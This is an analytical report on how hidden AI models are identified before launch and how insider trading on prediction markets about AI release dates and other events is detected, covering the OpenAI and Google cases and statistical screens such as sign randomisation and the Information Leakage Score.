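Writing style is a less direct clue. DEJAN compared styles with gzip, a common file compressor that shortens repeated passages. Two texts that share many phrases shrink more when compressed together, and the normalised compression distance measures this:

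NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the compressed size of a text, and xy is the two texts joined. A value near 0 means the texts have much in common. In DEJAN's comparison, Ox Alpha's output also pointed to GLM.

A model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends, is a weak clue to its identity. Reuters asked the model Hunter Alpha about its training data and got the answer May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Hunter Alpha could also handle one million tokens of text at once (its context window), which matched press reports about DeepSeek's expected V4. Many people concluded that it was V4, but Xiaomi then revealed that it had built the model, with a team led by a former DeepSeek researcher. Many models could have had the same cut-off and context window, so the match had a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

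Refusals and speed are also weak clues. Labs train their models to decline different requests, but a service can add its own filters that block a request before it reaches the model. Speed depends on the model's size, but also on the chips it runs on and how many people are using it.

Technical clues were a better guide to who made Ox Alpha than hints were. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that some people suspected Google because its employees had been posting vaguely on social media, while others suspected Microsoft. The analysis cited by IBTimes Australia had concluded by 22 August that the model was GLM, five days before Yicai Global reported Z.ai's confirmation.

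### Identifying a model statistically

Researchers use the term fingerprinting for identifying a model from its replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) treats it as a yes-or-no question of whether a particular target model wrote a given reply to a given prompt. *InterPol* (2026) trains a detector for this purpose on replies from the target and other models. Both methods need a target that the investigator can already query, so neither can identify a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used.

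*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tests a method for identifying a hidden model from a list of known ones. The test paired each of 12 models with each of 18 system prompts, making 216 cases. In each case, the method had to pick the right model from 27 candidates. Random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

The method starts by putting a question to the hidden model that suits the service, such as a medical question for a medical assistant. It then compares the candidates with the hidden model in three ways:

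- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the opening part of the hidden model's reply and continues it. A model is more likely than its rivals to continue its own text as it did originally.
- The hidden model and all the candidates answer a follow-up question about the reply.

The method scores each pair of replies half on meaning and half on wording. For wording, it uses the Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of short word sequences in the two replies. It then picks the candidate with the highest total.

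With three opening questions per case, the method named the right model 80.6% of the time and had it among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. The best earlier method in the comparison named the right model 48.1% of the time. With only one opening question, the method's accuracy was between 56.0% and 65.7%. Most errors on one of Xiaomi's models happened because its replies were much longer than those of the other models, which lowered its wording score even when the content matched.

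These figures come from a test in which the right answer was always on the list. An unreleased model would not be on the list, because investigators have no reference replies from it. Li and colleagues also tested the method with the true model removed from the candidates. They let it answer "none of these" unless the best candidate's score exceeded the second-best by a set margin. A wider margin rejected more unknown models, but also more correct matches. Even a correct "none of these" would not show that a model was new, since the investigator might have left an existing model off the list.

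A match to a model family is also poor evidence of a new model. Li and colleagues tested their method on two adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one for code and mathematics and one for medicine. In 8 of 12 cases it identified the original Llama model, which they counted as success because they wanted to trace each version to its source. In those 8 cases, someone using the method to look for new releases would have seen only the name of an existing model.

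Ox Alpha's token counts had the same limitation. The test passage came to 68 tokens with both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the test could not distinguish the two versions or show who had trained the model. Z.ai lets anyone download and adapt some GLM models, and according to 量子位 some people suspected that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had trained Ox Alpha from one of them. An adapted model would normally keep the GLM tokenizer. Until Z.ai commented, the match was consistent with an old GLM model under a new label, a new model from Z.ai, or another company's adaptation.

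Newer methods still test whether a model descends from a known one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that methods limited to a model's outputs are less reliable than those that can inspect its internals. *SetPrint* (2026) rewords a query in several ways and compares how two models' replies change. Among methods of its type that needed no training, it had the highest hit rate on a public benchmark at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

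### Timing and capability

These traces are most useful for showing that a model exists and that its launch is near. The makers of all three anonymous models in the table were confirmed within a week, and GPT-6.2 Astra launched 17 days after its label appeared in usage records. A name that appears only in code doesn't indicate when a model will launch, as "Mythos 5.5" shows. People who bet on release dates follow all these kinds of traces.

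The traces are much weaker evidence of how capable a model is. An identifier carries no information about capability, and early tests of anonymous models are usually small. Business Today's *What is Ox Alpha?* reported that the model had solved 8 of 10 coding tasks, against 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 62% for GLM-5. With only ten tasks, a score of 8 is compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, which includes both rivals' scores. The rivals' figures must also come from repeated attempts, partial credit or a different test, because one attempt at ten pass-or-fail tasks can only give a multiple of 10%.

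After the release, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, according to 24 Канал. That was the same score as GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model released in July. Developers had sent Ox Alpha more than 343 million requests in a week, but it was free, so heavy use was weak evidence of quality.

Blind voting on comparison sites is better evidence, because voters judge the output without knowing the maker. HappyHorse's first place showed that people preferred its videos to those of ByteDance and Kuaishou. However, a laboratory may test several variants and release a different one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 64 private models, an average of more than six per provider. Even when the maker confirms the link, the public may have tested an unfinished model. Xiaomi, for example, described Hunter Alpha as an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro.

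## Bets on the release dates of AI products

A model's name found in software can suggest that a launch is near, and people who know the timing can profit from it on prediction markets. The usual bet is a deadline contract. On Polymarket, a Yes share pays $1 if a company releases a named model by a given date, and nothing if it does not. Traders can also buy No shares, and the two prices add up to about $1.

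### How a deadline contract pays

Suppose a Yes share, which pays $1 if a model is released by 13 December and nothing otherwise, costs 40 cents. That price implies a 40% chance of release by then. A buyer who pays q dollars for a share and believes the chance is p expects to gain p − q dollars. This is about zero for someone with no information beyond what the price reflects. An employee who has seen the launch plan might put the chance at 95%, allowing for a last-minute delay, and would expect to gain 55 cents on each 40-cent share.

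The expected price of a bet that a product will be released by a given date falls as that date approaches, because each day without a release leaves less time for one. If traders see a 5% chance of a release on any given day, a Yes share with n days left should cost 1 − 0.95ⁿ dollars. That is 40 cents with ten days left, 23 cents with five and 5 cents on the last day. A price that holds steady through the final week is therefore higher than it should be without new information.

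Traders can bet on a release window by combining bets on different deadlines. In late November 2025 ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the market odds of Google releasing Gemini 3.0 Flash were 1% by 30 November, 9% by 15 December and 91% by 31 December, which implies about an 82% chance of release in the second half of December. An account called gladitya had staked $14,000 on that window by buying No on the first two dates and Yes on the third.

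Anyone who bought one share of each at those prices would have paid $2.81 to receive $3, a gain of under 7%. Gladitya's position was already up by more than 40%, so the account must have paid about 70 cents a share or less, before most traders agreed with it. Google released the model on 17 December. ChainCatcher took the matching positions of several accounts as a sign that their owners knew Google's schedule, but the owners could also have predicted the date well.

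### Why a release date suits an insider

The many people who prepare a launch know its date in advance, and they can bet on that date without understanding the model.

The outcome of such a bet is also clear-cut. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's contracts, gives the rules for one on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 17 November 2025. The model had to be open to the general public; an open beta or open waiting list counted, but a closed beta did not. Google also had to call it Gemini 3.0, or people had to recognise it as the successor to Gemini 2.0. Knowing that the model existed and worked well was therefore not useful to a tester for this bet unless they also knew when the public would get it.

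That contract covered a single day, and knowing the exact release date is even more useful for betting on a single day than on a deadline. When nobody outside the company knows the date, traders spread their money over many possible days, so a contract on any one day is cheap.

Finally, the bet pays quickly. The people who backed GPT-5.2 in December 2025 were paid within about a week. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once presented the chance to make money this way as a virtue, saying that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

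The main drawback of these markets for an insider is that they are small. The 17 November contract drew $497,000 of trading from 448 traders, or about $1,100 each. A purchase of tens of thousands of dollars raises the price the buyer has to pay, and anyone can see the purchase on the blockchain.

### The OpenAI bets

In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser in October 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history appeared on Polymarket and together bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, found the cluster, and its chief executive, Matt Saincome, said, "The tell is the clustering." Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces Wired's report on the finding.

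Chance is unlikely to explain 13 new wallets each making one large bet at the same time, but one person may have owned them all, or their owners may have copied the first purchase or seen the same public hint. The figure also counts only the winners.

Even a much larger cluster of new accounts is weak evidence of inside information. In October 2026, just before polls closed in Israel's election, hundreds of new accounts bet on Benjamin Netanyahu and the Likud party. Bloomberg found more than 600 wallets created on the same day. The bets soon became profitable, and Polymarket began reviewing dozens of the wallets. But the initial analysis was "far from conclusive", according to The Straits Times' *Polymarket investigates suspicious trades on Israel election*, because original research and luck can produce the same trades.

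The evidence for inside knowledge of GPT-5.2 is weaker. The four winning accounts made an average of only about $3,300. In *Prediction markets*, The Deep View doubted that anyone close to OpenAI would risk a place at one of the world's most valuable companies for a few thousand dollars. That is a fair point about employees, but an employee's friend or relative would have had less to lose, and a careful insider would keep the bet small.

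Unusual Whales also examined bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and stake size. Many of the flagged trades were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Others concerned the job of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again. The press was already reporting talks about a return by then, so the bettor could have got the idea from the news.

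Since 60 wallets held only 77 flagged positions, at least 43 of them had just one. A new account that places one big bet and disappears could belong to a cautious insider or to a newcomer drawn to the site by a headline about OpenAI. Without a false-alarm rate for these criteria, the 77 flagged positions can't be used to estimate the number of real leaks. The criteria can also miss insiders. The account in the Google case that prosecutors later brought was already 17 months old at the time of the bets that led to the charges.

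Firmer evidence came in February 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over prediction-market bets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

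OpenAI could investigate internally, so its finding is good evidence that inside information about the company has reached a prediction market at least once. It also weakens the argument that nobody would take the risk. But OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the dismissal doesn't confirm any of the 77 flagged positions, and it is unclear whether the person bet on a release date.

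### The case against a Google engineer

The most advanced criminal case involves a Google employee, although the charges concern search rankings and not an AI model. On 27 May 2026, prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint charging Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and authorities arrested him in New York the same day. Spagnuolo, an Italian citizen living in Switzerland, had worked at Google since 2014, most recently on information security. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that every fact in the complaint is an allegation.

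Google publishes Year in Search, its list of the year's top trending searches, each December. In October 2025 Polymarket began offering contracts on which people would appear in it. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the unpublished results on 15 October in an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner. An account called AlphaRaccoon placed its first Year in Search bets the next day.

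*Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that the account first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come top. Prosecutors say that on 27 November Spagnuolo checked the data again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. The account then bet on d4vd at odds close to zero. If the allegation is true, this switch is the most telling part of the trading record, because anyone might have guessed Lamar, while the bet on d4vd came just after a change in data that only Google's staff could see.

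Most of the money went to other bets. According to the complaint, the account risked about $2.75 million on some 25 outcomes. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the passage that lists the four largest bets, all on No. The last column shows the profit on each, calculated from its average price.

| Contract | Stake on No | Average price of No | Profit if No wins |
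|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori is the most searched person | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV is the most searched person | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump is the most searched person | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |
| Donald Trump is in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | about $88,000 |

Together these four bets would bring in about $790,000, roughly two-thirds of the $1.2 million that prosecutors say the account made. An insider can therefore earn a lot by betting that something will not happen, which in a release-date market means buying No on a date the insider knows is too early. Someone who looks only for winning long shots would miss such bets.

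The public noticed the account in December 2025, on the day Google published the results. InGame, a site that covers the betting industry, reported that an X user had called the trader a "Google insider" who had won 22 of 23 bets. One bet of $10,647 on d4vd, at 5 cents a share, had returned nearly $200,000.

The 22 wins are weaker evidence of inside knowledge than they seem. An account with no inside knowledge that made 23 independent bets, each with an 85% chance of success, would win at least 22 of them about 12% of the time. The d4vd bet is much stronger evidence, because its market price implied only about a 5% chance of success.

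Google had accidentally put the results online five or six hours early, so anyone who saw them could have bet on them without knowing anyone at the company. That could explain purchases made on the last day, but not the bets the account had been placing since October.

*Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) describes how the complaint connects the account to a named person. After winning, the trader moved about $5 million in cryptocurrency to another wallet, then through several exchanges and a service that advertises extra privacy. The AlphaRaccoon username disappeared from the account after people online began to suspect an insider.

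These precautions came too late, because about $149,980 had already gone from the same second wallet to an account at a payment company in November, before the contracts paid out. Someone had opened that account in Spagnuolo's name with his Italian identity card. According to his LinkedIn profile, Spagnuolo created an early open-source tool for analysing transactions on the Bitcoin blockchain.

The second link came from inside Google. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that the complaint relies heavily on the order in which the employee opened the data and the account traded. Access alone would have narrowed the search very little, because the employee had used what a Google spokesperson described to CBS News as "a tool available to all employees". The spokesperson also said that betting on such information was a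 serious breach of company policy. Google put Spagnuolo on leave. Polymarket wrote on X that it had flagged the trader itself and worked closely with the authorities.

Spagnuolo entered no plea at the first hearing and left court on a $2.25 million bond, ABC News reported. He has since pleaded not guilty, and his defence is that the bets were gambling. The commodities charge depends on whether the contracts count as swaps, a type of regulated financial contract. Sidley thinks that may be harder to prove for search rankings than for the bets on Venezuela's president that led to charges against a US soldier. In the soldier's case, the judge refused to dismiss the charges but left the question for trial, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). The gambling argument matters less for studying leaks than for the court, because it is about which law covers the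 bets and could succeed even if the trader knew the answers.

In November 2026 prosecutors told the defence that they mean to add a charge over bets on the release date of Gemini 3.0, which would extend the case directly to AI models. Gizmodo had reported in December 2025 that AlphaRaccoon made over $150,000 by picking the exact day of that launch. It added that the odds were much less lopsided than on some of the account's other bets, so traders must have thought this outcome more plausible.

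The Year in Search allegations make an innocent explanation for the Gemini bets less likely, but they don't rule one out, because someone who followed Google closely might have guessed the launch date. Prosecutors say Google's records show that Spagnuolo knew the search rankings when the account bet on them. They would need evidence that he also knew the launch date when the account bet on Gemini.

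## Statistical tests for inside knowledge in prediction markets

Prosecutors can compare a trader's bets with a company's access records, but most people who study prediction markets have only the bets, many of which are on Polymarket's public ledger. In 2026, researchers began testing whether some traders win more often, or some prices move earlier, than luck can explain.

Researchers use these tests to look for informed trading, meaning trading on knowledge that other traders lack, whether or not the trader obtained it lawfully. Informed traders include an employee who has seen a launch plan and a hobbyist with a good model of past launches. Researchers have scored one wallet's bets in one market, an account's whole record, and a market's price movement before the news.

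### One wallet in one market

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, examined more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the rest. Five things raise the score:

- The bet is large compared with other people's bets.
- The bet is large compared with the same trader's other bets.
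- The bet made a profit.
- The trader placed it shortly before the event.
- The trader bet heavily in one direction.

Before the American and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, six new wallets bought Yes shares in a contract on a US strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents, and together made about $1.2 million. An account called Magamyman placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000.

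The screen flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate they made about $143 million in anomalous profit.

A 70% win rate is not suspicious by itself, because people who buy favourites at about 70 cents a share will win that often without special knowledge. Mitts and Ofir therefore used a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to break any real link between traders and outcomes, and records the win rate after each shuffle. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance produced.

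That number depends heavily on the sample size. If the 210,718 pairs were independent, the standard deviation of their win rate would be about 0.1 percentage points, so a gap of only six points would be 60 standard deviations. The test is strong evidence that the flagged group differs from random traders, but it does not estimate how many people in the group had inside information.

A more serious problem is that the screen selects bets partly for being profitable, so a high win rate among them is not independent evidence of inside knowledge. Suppose 1,000 people with no inside knowledge each place an even-money bet, and 500 win. A screen that gives points for profit might flag 70 of the winners and 30 of the losers. The flagged group would then have a 70% win rate without any inside knowledge. A permutation test corrects for this only if each shuffled dataset goes through the same screen,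 including the profit criterion, before the wins are counted.

The $143 million estimate has the same weakness, since a screen that favours profitable bets will find profit. Mitts and Ofir call the figure almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen covers only purchases, ignores positions under $500 and cannot catch insiders who deliberately bet small. But profits from any lucky or merely skilful traders in the flagged group inflate the estimate. The total averages about $680 per flagged pair, far below the sums in the Iran case. There are also more than four flagged pairs for every wallet in the study, which is a lot for people with advance knowledge of a single secret, though several of a wallet's markets may concern the same event.

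Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they cannot see a trader's full portfolio, so a winning bet may have been part of a hedge. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen" and says that many of the cases concern elections. Some traders had built state and county models of the 2024 presidential race. Mitts counts these models as non-public information because nobody else had them. Someone who worked out OpenAI's next launch from its past schedule would also have non-public information in this sense, without any leak.

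The timing criterion also fits release dates poorly. In the interview, Mitts describes it as whether a bet is placed very close to the market's expiry. An employee who learns a launch date three weeks ahead can buy immediately, while the price is low, and would score low on timing.

A simpler test by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective avoids part of the circularity, because it selects bets by features that anyone could see before the outcome. The group compared the results of long shots, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents a share or less, across market categories. Overall, 14% won, as one would expect at such odds, so a category in which far more win stands out. The group's follow-up covered all markets settled by 5 May 2026. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* that the 152 wallets the follow-up flagged in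 military and defence markets had made $8 million.

A high win rate for long-shot bets in one category does not show which traders are insiders, because some long shots win in every category. Researchers could run the same test on AI release dates, but markets with only a few hundred traders may contain too few large bets at long odds.

### An account's whole record

Roberto Gómez-Cram and co-authors studied accounts instead of single bets. They used Polymarket's complete transaction history from 2023 to 2025, which covers 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes their method at length, but this second-hand account contains at least one error. It dates the six-wallet Iran trades to October 2024, while its source, Mitts and Ofir, dates them to February 2026.

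The method is called sign randomisation, and for each account it works as follows:

1. Add up the account's real profit or loss.
2. Keep every trade's market, size, price and time, but choose at random whether the account was buying or selling.
3. Make that choice once per event, so that related bets change direction together. For example, a bet on Trump to win and a bet on Harris to lose count as one decision.
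4. Recalculate the profit, and repeat the process 10,000 times.
5. Class the account as a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the real one.

The test classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners. Another 29% made money, but no more than random choices often would have. Together with market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, the skilled winners made more than 30% of all gains on the platform.

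The 3.14% alone does not show that anyone is skilled, because about 5% of accounts with a long enough record would pass the test even if every account chose sides at random. Persistence is better evidence. Gómez-Cram and co-authors classified accounts using some of each account's events, then tested them again on the rest. Of the accounts that passed the first test, 44% passed the second, compared with roughly 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers.

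As Nechepurenko describes it, though, the test can class traders as skilled when they only have a habit of buying favourites. Someone with no special knowledge who buys 90-cent shares in ten unrelated events has a 35% chance of winning all ten bets. If they do, the test would class the account as skilled, because random directions would match that record only once in 1,024 tries. People who habitually buy favourites may also pass repeatedly, which could explain some of the persistence.

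The test also misses an insider who bets on only one event, because half of the random versions would do equally well. Even four wins out of four are not enough, because random choices would match them 6.25% of the time. For reliable results, Gómez-Cram and co-authors limited their main analysis to accounts that had traded on at least ten events.

Accounts that pass may be skilled for many reasons. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency contracts make up about 90% of Polymarket's trading volume, and a trader can do well in them by reading injury reports or transaction data faster than others. AI release dates fall in the remaining 10%. An account's skill label is calculated over all its bets, so it is weak evidence of why the account won on a particular launch.

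Gómez-Cram and co-authors wrote a separate rule to find people who bet once. It flags an account that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event and stopped trading once the event was settled. The account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758 and a mean of $15,013.

These accounts' net buying predicted how contracts ended, with a t-statistic of 8.65, well above the roughly 2 that researchers usually look for. But the rule selects only accounts that made money, and the usual way to make money on a single event is to back the right side, so the bets of 1,950 lucky newcomers would also match the outcomes.

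The better evidence comes from bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Gómez-Cram and co-authors examined three accounts that bet on it shortly before it happened. One had made $409,882, and US prosecutors have charged a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with making about $409,881 from such bets. The close match suggests that the rule can catch a real insider. But the researchers used this case to motivate the rule, so it is not an independent test. It also leaves about 1,900 other accounts unexplained.

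Many innocent accounts are also short-lived. Besides newcomers drawn in by the news, Nechepurenko lists accounts opened to collect promotional rewards, bots built for one event, and legitimate traders who use a new account each time for privacy. Accounts with very little activity are common on the platform. LeCompte reports that a February 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova found 114,861 accounts with exactly one trade.

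The rule would also have missed the 17-month-old account in the Google case. An insider could evade the rule by opening an account early or by later placing one small bet on something else. One of the three Maduro accounts later made a $4,000 trade in an unrelated market.

### A market's price before the news

The third approach ignores who traded and looks only at the price. If information leaks, some of the price move should happen before the public learns the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, turns this into a number called the Information Leakage Score (ILS):

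ILS = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

The final value is 1 if the contract resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. A score of 1 means the whole move happened before the news, and 0 means none of it did. A negative score means the price had moved in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose a contract opens at 0.20, stands at 0.55 just before the news and resolves Yes. The price rose by 0.35 before the news, out of a total rise of 0.80, so the score is 0.35 / 0.80, or about 0.44.

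The formula gives misleading scores when the outcome was nearly certain from the start. One real contract opened at 0.94, reached 0.996 before the assumed news time and resolved Yes. Its score is 0.056 / 0.060 = 0.93, which looks like an almost complete leak even though the price had moved less than six cents.

Nechepurenko therefore sets three conditions. The opening price must be between 0.10 and 0.90, and the total move must be at least 0.05. The score must also stay roughly the same when the assumed time of the news shifts a little.

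Even a score that meets these conditions does not distinguish a leak from anticipation. If a newspaper reports a planned launch date on Monday and the company confirms it on Thursday, a score measured up to Thursday includes purchases by people who read the report. Anyone scoring an AI release needs the time of the first public report, which may be much earlier than the company's announcement.

All the work on this score comes from single-author preprints by Nechepurenko, who is in the research department of Devnull FZCO, a company in Dubai. The preprints report their own failures in unusual detail, but some of their figures do not agree with each other.

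### Correcting release dates for time

A contract on whether a model will be released by a deadline should lose value with each day without news. A level price may therefore already reflect new information, which the simple score misses.

Take a 30-day contract that opens at 0.40, and assume that the chance of a release is the same every day. Let s be the chance that a given day passes without one. The opening price implies a 60% chance that all 30 days pass quietly, so s³⁰ = 0.60. After 20 quiet days, the chance of a release in the remaining ten is

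1 − s¹⁰ = 1 − 0.60^(1/3) ≈ 0.16

The fair price has therefore dropped from 0.40 to about 0.16, although nothing has happened.

Now suppose that the contract still trades at 0.40 on day 20 and the company releases the model that day. The simple score is (0.40 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0, which suggests no leak. The corrected score measures the gap from the fair price instead:

(0.40 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.41

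The price stayed 24 cents above the level it would have reached through the passage of time alone. The cause may have been a leak or a public clue, such as the model's name appearing in usage records.

The correction depends heavily on the assumed daily chance. In the example, that chance is about 1.7%, taken from the opening price. Nechepurenko's method instead estimates it from how quickly events happened in earlier contracts. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) had only five contracts for company announcements, which gave a rate of about 0.156 a day. With that rate, the formula gives an expected price of about 0.32 on day 20, and the corrected score falls from 0.41 to 0.14.

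The faster rate fits this example poorly. It implies about a 99% chance of release within 30 days, which contradicts the opening price of 0.40. The mismatch arises because Nechepurenko estimated the rate only from contracts in which the event happened.

A constant daily chance of release is also unrealistic for AI models. If a laboratory usually releases a new version every ten to twelve weeks, people think a release is much more likely in week eleven than in week seven. The fair price of a contract that expires after week twelve may then hardly fall during the first weeks. A watcher who assumed a constant chance would mistake this steady price for evidence of a leak, even if traders had relied only on the usual release schedule.

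### Tests of the score on real markets

Nechepurenko first tried the score on 725 markets about military, corporate and regulatory events, where insiders could plausibly trade. The pilot also included 683 control markets, mostly on sports results and counts, such as the number of posts someone would write. The control markets should have shown less leakage, but a larger share of them had positive scores.

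The likely cause was the choice of news time. Nechepurenko did not have the time of the first report for these markets, and assumed in the pilot that the news came 24 hours before the contract's formal settlement. That works for a football match, which ends shortly before its contract settles. But a court ruling or an election result may be public for days before settlement, so the score for such a market may cover a period when the answer was already public.

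The share of positive scores fell when the assumed news time moved to six hours before settlement, and it reached zero at two hours and one hour. Because the score depends this much on a guessed time, it cannot be evidence of a leak.

Nechepurenko looked more closely at one market, on whether a particular politician would be named in newly released documents about Jeffrey Epstein. It opened at 0.17, stood at 0.63 at the assumed news time and resolved Yes, for a score of 0.55. Nechepurenko then searched news reports and found that the relevant release had come almost four days earlier than assumed. Using the earlier time raised the score only slightly, to 0.57.

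However, one wallet accounted for about 93% of the Yes purchases before that release, and it had traded in more than 5,000 markets since 2022. Its owner looks like a professional trader, and Nechepurenko concluded that the score was not evidence of informed trading. The preprint also gives this market a score of −4.24 for a news time six hours before settlement. The formula cannot produce that score, because a contract that opens at 0.17 and resolves Yes cannot score below about −0.20.

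A second worked case shows how much a deadline contract's score depends on the news time. The contract asked whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026 and attracted $269 million of trading. It opened at 0.25 and stood at 0.335 just before the public learned of an American rescue operation inside Iran, which gives a score of +0.113. The price then fell almost to zero because traders did not think the rescue met the contract's terms, so the score measured an hour before settlement is −0.331. The contract nevertheless resolved Yes. Nechepurenko tried to score 18 Iran contracts, and only this one had all the necessary data.

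The largest test went worse still. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, began with 12,708 markets and applied one requirement after another.

| Requirement | Markets left |
|---|---|
| Military, regulatory or corporate subject, at least $50,000 traded | 12,708 |
| Software could classify how the contract settles | 2,375 |
| The contract was not a deadline that passed without the event | 1,151 |
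| A language model could date the event with enough confidence | 442 |
| Complete price history | 358 |
| Opening price, total move and timing within the limits | 88 |
| Score roughly stable when the news time shifts | 12 |

The fall from 12,708 is less dramatic than it looks because many of the original markets did not belong in the group. Nechepurenko checked 30 of the markets that the software could not classify. Half of the ten supposedly military ones were about esports, some of them included because of the word "strike" in the game title Counter-Strike. Other markets in the sample were bets on basketball statistics or weekly share prices.

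A more damaging check used 32 markets that Nechepurenko had collected from eight episodes of publicly suspected insider trading. The method produced a score for only one of them, a contract on US approval of bitcoin funds. The score was 0.012, which indicates almost no early movement, and it was not stable. The software could not classify many of the other markets because their wording was ambiguous. For example, a contract about Maduro being in US "custody" could refer to several different moments. The preprint's summary reports 14 unclassifiable markets, but its list of the 32 marks 20.

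The three Google Year in Search contracts in the collection were among those excluded. The April contract on US forces in Iran, the earlier study's worked example, was also excluded, because the language model's confidence in the event's date was now too low.

Dating events was generally unreliable. Nechepurenko had a different language model redate 50 of the events, and it returned a usable date for 45. The two models agreed on the day for 26 of these (57.8%), below the 90% target. Agreement was 78.9% for military and corporate events, which usually happen at a definite moment, and 35.7% for slow official processes such as rule-making.

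Companies announce AI releases publicly, so their dates should be among the easier ones to establish. But OpenAI previewed GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026 and released it on 3 September, so a score could use either day.

The 88 computed scores show no general sign of leaks. Nechepurenko split them into six groups by subject and period, and the median score was negative in every group, meaning that prices had typically moved away from the eventual outcome before the event. Time decay explains part of this movement, since a Yes contract loses value on every quiet day and then jumps when the event happens. Correcting for decay moved the median score of one group of official decisions from −0.21 to −0.02, but the median for scheduled announcements since late 2024 barely changed, from −0.80 to −0.84.

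These corrected scores are hard to check. The preprint derives a sensible formula for the expected price, but the version it gives for practical use would make that price 0 on the opening day instead of the opening price.

The requirements also remove bets on No by people who know a launch will slip, because the study excludes every deadline that passes without the event. Scoring such bets would require knowing when the delay became public, and companies often do not announce delays to dates they never confirmed.

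### Order flow and wallet age

Prices show only the result of trading, so Nechepurenko also proposes measures of the trading itself. Most of these measures come from stock-market research. They are easier to apply on Polymarket, where the public record shows whether each trade was a purchase or a sale.

Order imbalance compares purchases of Yes shares with sales over a short period, such as 15 minutes:

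imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

If traders buy $9,000 of Yes shares and sell $1,000, the imbalance is 0.8. A high imbalance that lasts for hours without public news may mean that a trader has inside information. It may also mean that a rumour is circulating in a private chat, or that bots are copying one large trade.

Price impact measures how far the price moves for each dollar of net buying. Researchers estimate it from many trades as the slope of a line fitted to price changes against net buying. The slope tends to be steep when sellers fear that buyers know more than they do and raise their prices quickly, but also when a market has few traders and any large order moves the price. Contracts on AI release dates often have few traders, so a steep slope there is weak evidence of informed trading.

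Wallet novelty is a score for how new and single-minded a trader looks. It rises in four situations:

- The wallet is less than 48 hours old.
- It has traded in fewer than three other markets.
- Most of its money came from a single source.
- It buys within two hours of the contract's settlement.

The first two conditions would describe most of the wallets that appeared before OpenAI's browser launch, but also anyone who joined Polymarket that day after reading about the launch. The source of the money is more useful, because if several new wallets were funded from the same place, one person may control them all. The two-hour condition helps little with a deadline contract whose settlement time depends on the release, because a watcher cannot know in advance when the last two hours begin.

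A watcher can calculate imbalance, price impact and most of wallet novelty while a contract is still trading, so these measures could in principle give a warning before an announcement. By contrast, Mitts and Ofir's test requires knowing who made a profit, the test by Gómez-Cram and co-authors requires a finished record, and the ILS requires the time of the news.

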